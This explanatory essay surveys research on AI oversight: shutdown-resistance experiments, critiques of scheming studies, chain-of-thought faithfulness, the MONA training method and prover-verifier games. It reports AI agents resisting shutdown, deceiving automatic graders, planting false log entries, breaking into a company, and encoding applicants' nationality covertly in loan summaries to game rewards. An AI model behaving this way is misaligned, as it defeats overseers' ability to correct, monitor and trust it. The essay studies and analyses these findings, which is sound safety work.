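Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted the shutdown. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user. A survival instinct doesn't explain why the instruction's position should matter. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the resistance either, because "literally any other instruction"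 leaves very little room for misunderstanding.

People on both sides of the discussion came to agree that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, but they disagreed about how reassuring this is. A critic of the Google DeepMind team argued that this is what people had worried about, since being switched off interferes with almost any goal, and a model can work that out without valuing survival. The paperclip maximiser resists shutdown for the same reason. A member of the team replied that a model that adopts the goal in its instructions is much safer than one that brings its own goal to every situation, because a developer can put limits in the instructions.

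The experiment supports the team's explanation of the agents' motive. It is weaker evidence about safety, because developers can write clear rules only for conflicts they have foreseen. OpenAI had told the agents in ExploitGym that they would fail if they didn't use the intended flaw, but the agents put enormous effort into getting around this requirement.

### Lessons from the signing apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research of this kind with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She might have been combining words to name something new, or signing for the water and then for the bird.

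The psychologist Herb Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk. He recorded every session and found that the trainers had unknowingly been giving Nim hints. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was a jumble of "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you". Nim may have learned only that if he kept signing, an orange would eventually arrive.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see the same weaknesses in research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want. They say this research relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions, and uses words such as "deliberately" where a simpler explanation might do. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then gave it a chance to disable its overseers, which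 it sometimes did. The experiment shows that the model could disable its overseers, but it is poor evidence that the model would do so without such strong encouragement.

Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to say in advance what else could explain a result, though they don't conclude that scheming is impossible. The Google DeepMind team's work on shutdown is a good example, because an agent trying to survive would have produced different results from one trying to complete its task.

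One researcher who runs such tests replied that control conditions matter less when the aim is to find out whether a model ever breaks its developer's rules, because a single clear case disproves the claim that it never does. That is right, but explaining why the model broke the rule requires a different experiment.

The Hugging Face incident makes part of the criticism out of date, because nobody told those agents to succeed at all costs and they did real damage to a company. The criticism applies more to claims about the agents' motives. An AI model that reads a transcript and labels the agent "altruistic" may be reading too much into it, as Washoe's trainers perhaps did with the swan.

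### Can investigators trust a model's written reasoning?

Much of this evidence comes from the text a model writes before it acts or answers, often called its chain of thought. This text reads like a person thinking aloud, but it can leave out things that the model's answer depends on.

To measure how often a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer, researchers have added hints to exam questions. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which the hint was, for example, somebody else's answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning mentioned using the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

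When written reasoning doesn't mention a motive, this is weak evidence that the motive was absent. For example, if a model uses a hint in 100 of 200 answers and admits it in 25 of those, the other 175 answers don't mention the hint, but the model used it in 75 of them, or 43%. The missing mention therefore lowers the probability that the model used the hint only from 50% to 43%.

A model that doesn't mention a hint in its reasoning isn't necessarily being deceptive. People often can't say what influenced them either. The figures also come from short exam questions and older models. An agent on a long task may have to write down its plans to keep track of them, which would make its reasoning more revealing.

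What a model does write can be much better evidence, especially if it then does what it wrote. OpenAI's August report says that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders, and showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. If an agent writes that it will fake a record and then fakes one, there is little doubt about its plan, though its motive may be less clear.

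OpenAI now intends to monitor its models' reasoning more widely. This will work only as long as the models keep writing down what they are doing. Summerfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can learn to hide their intentions when developers monitor their reasoning to prevent cheating. If a developer punished every mention of cheating, the models might cheat just as much while their reasoning looked innocent. For this reason, METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not penalizing models during training for what they write in their reasoning.

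Investigators also need a reliable record of what the agent did. METR found that the ExploitGym agents put a lot of effort into altering the records of their actions, though they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler false entries.

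## By whose standards should an AI's choices be judged?

Even with a complete record of what an AI agent did, someone still has to judge whether it chose well. People judge machines somewhat differently from how they judge each other.

### Losing trust in an algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react to a machine's errors. It introduces them with an example like this one. A driver leaves her usual route to avoid traffic, guesses wrong and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug it off, but if her satnav had made the same mistake, she might stop using it.

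In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read about real past applicants and estimated how well each had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same estimates from the same kind of information. Before the main choice, the researchers gave four groups different experience:

- One group saw 15 of the model's estimates and how the students had really done.
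- One made 15 estimates of their own and saw how the students had done.
- One did both.
- One did neither.

Everyone then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. Each estimate within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. On average, people would have earned $1.78 with the model's estimates and $1.38 with their own. Yet those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them.

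The pattern held when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also held when they chose between the model's estimates and a stranger's. Pride in their own work therefore can't be the whole explanation, though more people chose the model when the alternative was a stranger's estimates than when it was their own.

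Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger of the two airline experiments, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. People who had watched it made a closer guess of about 15. But seeing their own forecasts also lowered what people expected of themselves, from about 17 states to 8, so they still had reason to prefer the model. Among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The people in this group who didn't choose the model made a mistake if they wanted the money.

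Later work qualifies the idea that people dislike algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in three further studies that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. The earlier evidence they review was mixed. For example, people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes, but were readier to accept an argument about a logic problem if they believed a computer had produced it.

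So people may trust an algorithm too much before they see it fail and too little afterwards. These experiments took place before chatbots became common, and reactions may differ now that many people see an AI make mistakes every day.

### Blaming robots and blaming people

Some choices bring blame even when everything goes as intended. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues asked 316 people in two online experiments about a version of the trolley problem. A runaway train in a mine will kill the four miners aboard unless somebody switches it to another track, where it will kill one person. Some participants read that a repairman had to decide, and others that a robot did.

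People judged the same act in the same situation differently depending on whether the robot or the man performed it. They expected the robot more strongly than the man to sacrifice one miner to save four, and blamed it more than him for doing nothing. They generally thought the man was allowed to make the sacrifice, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

The difference doesn't appear in every dilemma. When one person's death was the means of saving the others, people judged sacrificing that person to be worse than doing nothing, for both the robot and the human. In *AI in the Sky*, which concerns a military drone strike, more than 80% of participants said the missile should be launched, whether a human pilot or an artificial agent was deciding, but they still blamed humans and machines differently. The paper suggests that people more readily see a pilot as part of a social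 structure, such as a chain of command, and that this affects which justifications they accept.

Scheutz and Malle want findings like these to inform the requirements that robots must meet for people to accept them. Such findings can help predict which robots the public will tolerate, but they can't show that a robot chose badly. The same choice has the same outcome for the miners whether a person or a robot works the switch. Someone who defends a stricter rule for one of them has to point to a difference that matters, such as the fact that a company can install the robot's policy in ten thousand mines.

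### What is a fair comparison?

It is also easy to compare the abilities of machines and humans unfairly. The psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes performance, which is what a system does on a particular test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. He separates them because, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains, a gap in scores may come from how researchers gave the test to each side. The paper also cites work showing that extra demands in a task can hide a model's abilities.

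Firestone's proposal for making comparisons fair, as *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises it, has three parts:

1. Limit the machine as people are limited. If people see a picture for a fraction of a second and only its centre is sharp, the machine shouldn't get a perfect copy.
2. Limit people as the machine is limited. If the machine must choose from a fixed list of labels, people should have to use the same list.
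3. Fit the task to each side. If pressing a button is a natural way for a person to answer but not for the machine, each may need its own way to show the same knowledge.

The second step can change how foolish a machine looks. Some image-recognition programs confidently call a pattern of coloured static a robin, but they have no way to answer "static that looks slightly like a robin". Nobody would call it a robin unprompted, yet when Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people such images and a choice of labels, most did better than chance at picking the machine's label.

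Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that a previously reported difference between people and machines in recognising objects disappeared under more equal conditions. They also warn that researchers tend to interpret results from a human point of view, and may assume that a machine that solves a task must solve it as people do.

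A careless comparison with people can make an algorithm look better or worse than it is. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* therefore recommends giving people and algorithms the same individual questions and recruiting enough people who are new to the task.

Fairness of this kind matters most to someone asking what a system knows or how it works. A hospital about to use a program to read scans needs to know how well it will perform on the hospital's own scans. If the program fails on blurred images, its competence with sharp ones doesn't help patients whose scans are blurred. The distinction between competence and performance does help the hospital decide what to do next, since a better scanner may fix a performance problem but not a lack of competence.

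### Whose objective counts?

A fair test still needs an objective to score against. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi excuse some of a language model's falsehoods because its training rewarded something else, but they don't conclude that users should accept those falsehoods. They argue that if AI systems are to help with decisions in medicine or diplomacy, the systems' output has to meet clearly defined criteria, and developers should train them on objectives that match those criteria.

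A user can reasonably go further and judge an AI's choices without considering what it was trained to do. Someone who buys a clock to tell the time can call it a bad clock even if its maker only wanted it to be pretty. A patient who gets a false answer about a drug has the same kind of complaint, and the developer can't answer it by pointing out that the sentence was a likely continuation of the text.

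Saying that the tool failed her is different from saying that the system was irrational, and the two problems need different fixes. If the objective was wrong, making the system better at pursuing it may make things worse for her.

### Deferring to the record and judging by results

When an AI does something odd, the people responsible for it could defer to its record, judge the action by its results, or permit only what they can endorse in advance. Two cases show where these three standards lead to different judgments.

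An AI that controls a city's water supply switches off a main pump at the busiest time of day. No engineer can see why, but the shutdown prevents a surge of pressure that would have burst a pipe.

An AI summarises loan applications and then decides whether to approve them. Its summaries read well and never mention nationality, but it uses the tone of each one to signal the applicant's nationality, and it rejects some people because of their nationality.

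Deferring to a good record gives the right answer about the pump. Deference would always be right if the agent were instrumentally efficient relative to the engineers, and it can be right for less capable agents that have a good record in the same conditions. But deference would also let the loan system continue, because a record protects people only against the kinds of harm that someone has counted. If the system's record consists of how often its decisions match the bank's preferred outcomes, using nationality may even improve it.

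Results seem a better guide, since nobody has to understand the action to judge them. But in the pump case, the result is a pipe that didn't burst. To see that the AI was right, the engineers would have to work out what would have happened otherwise, perhaps with a simulation. Results also depend on luck as well as skill, and some harms are too rare to show up in time. If a type of action causes a disaster once in 1,000 uses, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 uses will all go well.

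Judging the loan system by its results would work if somebody measured the right results. An auditor could submit each application twice, changing only the nationality, and compare the decisions, but she would first have to suspect that nationality affected them.

### Rewarding only what people can endorse

The third standard has been stated more exactly than the others, in a training method from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that an agent may learn a plan that scores well but harms people, and that is too complicated for them to recognise as harmful. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, which they can't do if nobody recognises the harm.

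In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for what it leads to. If *r₀* is the reward for the current step, *r₁* the reward for the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, training favours the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes every reward after the current step and puts one new term in their place:

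r₀ + A₀

Here *A₀* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer could see beforehand that they were worth taking.

In a toy example from the paper, an agent moves around a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want one box in the hole, and the camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent does this in 5 moves, it scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole. If that takes 15 moves, it scores 2 − 0.15 = 1.85.

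An agent that adds up future rewards will learn to block the camera. Under MONA, pushing a box towards the camera carries a penalty of 0.01, and it earns no approval because the overseer can't see how it helps get a box into the hole. She can withhold approval without realising that the move is the start of a cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a general version of this. At each step, an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to influence all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current situation, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

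### What the experiments found

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. For example, if the problem is to say whether a number is prime, a model could test only numbers that aren't prime, such as 4, 6 and 8, and then write a program that always answers "no". Every test would be correct, and the program would pass them all.

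Ordinary training taught the model to exploit the tests in roughly this way. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would cheat like this in normal use.

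The loan case came from the second setting. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it hardly ever triggered a penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary presented these figures as a good sign when she was Welsh, but included a warning that she had very little money to spare when the researchers changed only her nationality to English.

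Changing applicants' nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score. It made no difference to the MONA model, whose score was about the best possible without using nationality. The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so the penalty can't be the only reason it hid the information.

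The third setting was the grid with the camera. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent counted rewards. The further ahead it counted, the more likely it was to block the camera. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed to count further ahead to do the job at all, but there was still a middle range of steps at which it did the job honestly.

These results are clear but come from small, artificial tasks. The two tasks with language models had only two steps each, and automatic scoring took the place of a human overseer.

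### What counts as approval?

MONA depends on the overseer judging a step before anyone sees how it turns out. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result to score the summary. The hidden signals came back, because summaries that nudged the frozen copy towards the "right" decision scored better.

An overseer can still choose how strict a standard to apply. Under the strictest, she asks whether the step would help her if she had to finish the task herself. Under a looser one, she asks whether it looks useful, given that the agent will carry on. The looser standard lets the agent do better than she could, because judging a plan is often easier than thinking of one. She could also ask a prediction market how well the agent will do after a given step. But traders might spot the signal in a loan summary and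 correctly predict a high score without explaining why, and she would then approve the trick without knowing it.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Developers have to catch this in other ways and keep each step small enough to judge.

MONA's drawback is that the agent won't learn a good plan that looks pointless to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to get with MONA. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of January 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. That reason is weaker now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eighteen months later.

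The third standard, endorsement in advance, gives the wrong answer for the pump, because the engineers wouldn't have approved the action and the pipe would have burst. For the loan system, the standard works better in training than as a check on the finished system. People who check the finished system's summaries will approve them, because the summaries look fine. But if people use approval to train the system, it gets no reward for helping its later decision with a hidden signal, so training doesn't encourage it to learn one.

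### The price of answers that people can check

The engineers would have let the AI switch off the pump if it could have shown them why. Training a system to do that can have its own drawback. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They use "legibility" to mean how easily someone can check a solution.

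A model trained only to get the right answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and ended up largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

The researchers then tried a game between two models:

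1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, plays one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, and the game repeats.

By the end, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful solutions were right much more often. They were still right less often than solutions from the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

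The game worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of that size, and the solutions were hard for people to follow when it was as large as the prover. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch over the rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues had the model use the same text for its working and its explanation, so making the explanation clearer may have restricted the working. They suggested that a second model could rewrite the solution afterwards. Kim and Lee (2026) develop this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only for correctness, then train a "translator" to put its solution into a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer.

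A valid proof is enough for a mathematics problem, however the solver found it, but for a loan decision the actual reason matters too. A translator could write a sound case for refusing the English applicant, whose income barely covers her spending, even if the system refused her because of her nationality. People who check such explanations learn whether a decision can be defended, but not why the system made it.

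### When is it worth insisting on approval?

Whether to defer to an AI or require human approval depends on what is at stake. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 odd-looking actions, of which 980 are good and worth €1,000 each, and 20 are harmful. Reviewers approve 700 of the good actions and reject the other 280 because they can't see the point of them. They also approve 8 of the harmful actions, which look sensible.

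| Cost of each harmful action | Allow everything | Allow only what reviewers approve |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €780,000 | €620,000 |
| €40,000 | €180,000 | €380,000 |

Review prevents 280 good actions, worth €280,000 in total, and 12 harmful ones. It saves money overall if each harmful action would cost more than €280,000 ÷ 12, or about €23,300.

Explanations can raise or lower this figure. If clear explanations let reviewers recognise 900 of the good actions, review gives up only €80,000 and is worthwhile when each harmful action costs more than about €6,700. But if the explanations are also so persuasive that reviewers approve 18 of the 20 harmful actions, review stops only two, and the figure rises to €40,000.

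The calculation assumes that whoever chooses the standard also suffers the harm. A bank that counts only its own losses may find that it does best by leaving its loan system unconstrained, but the applicants it refuses because of their nationality would judge the harm to be greater.
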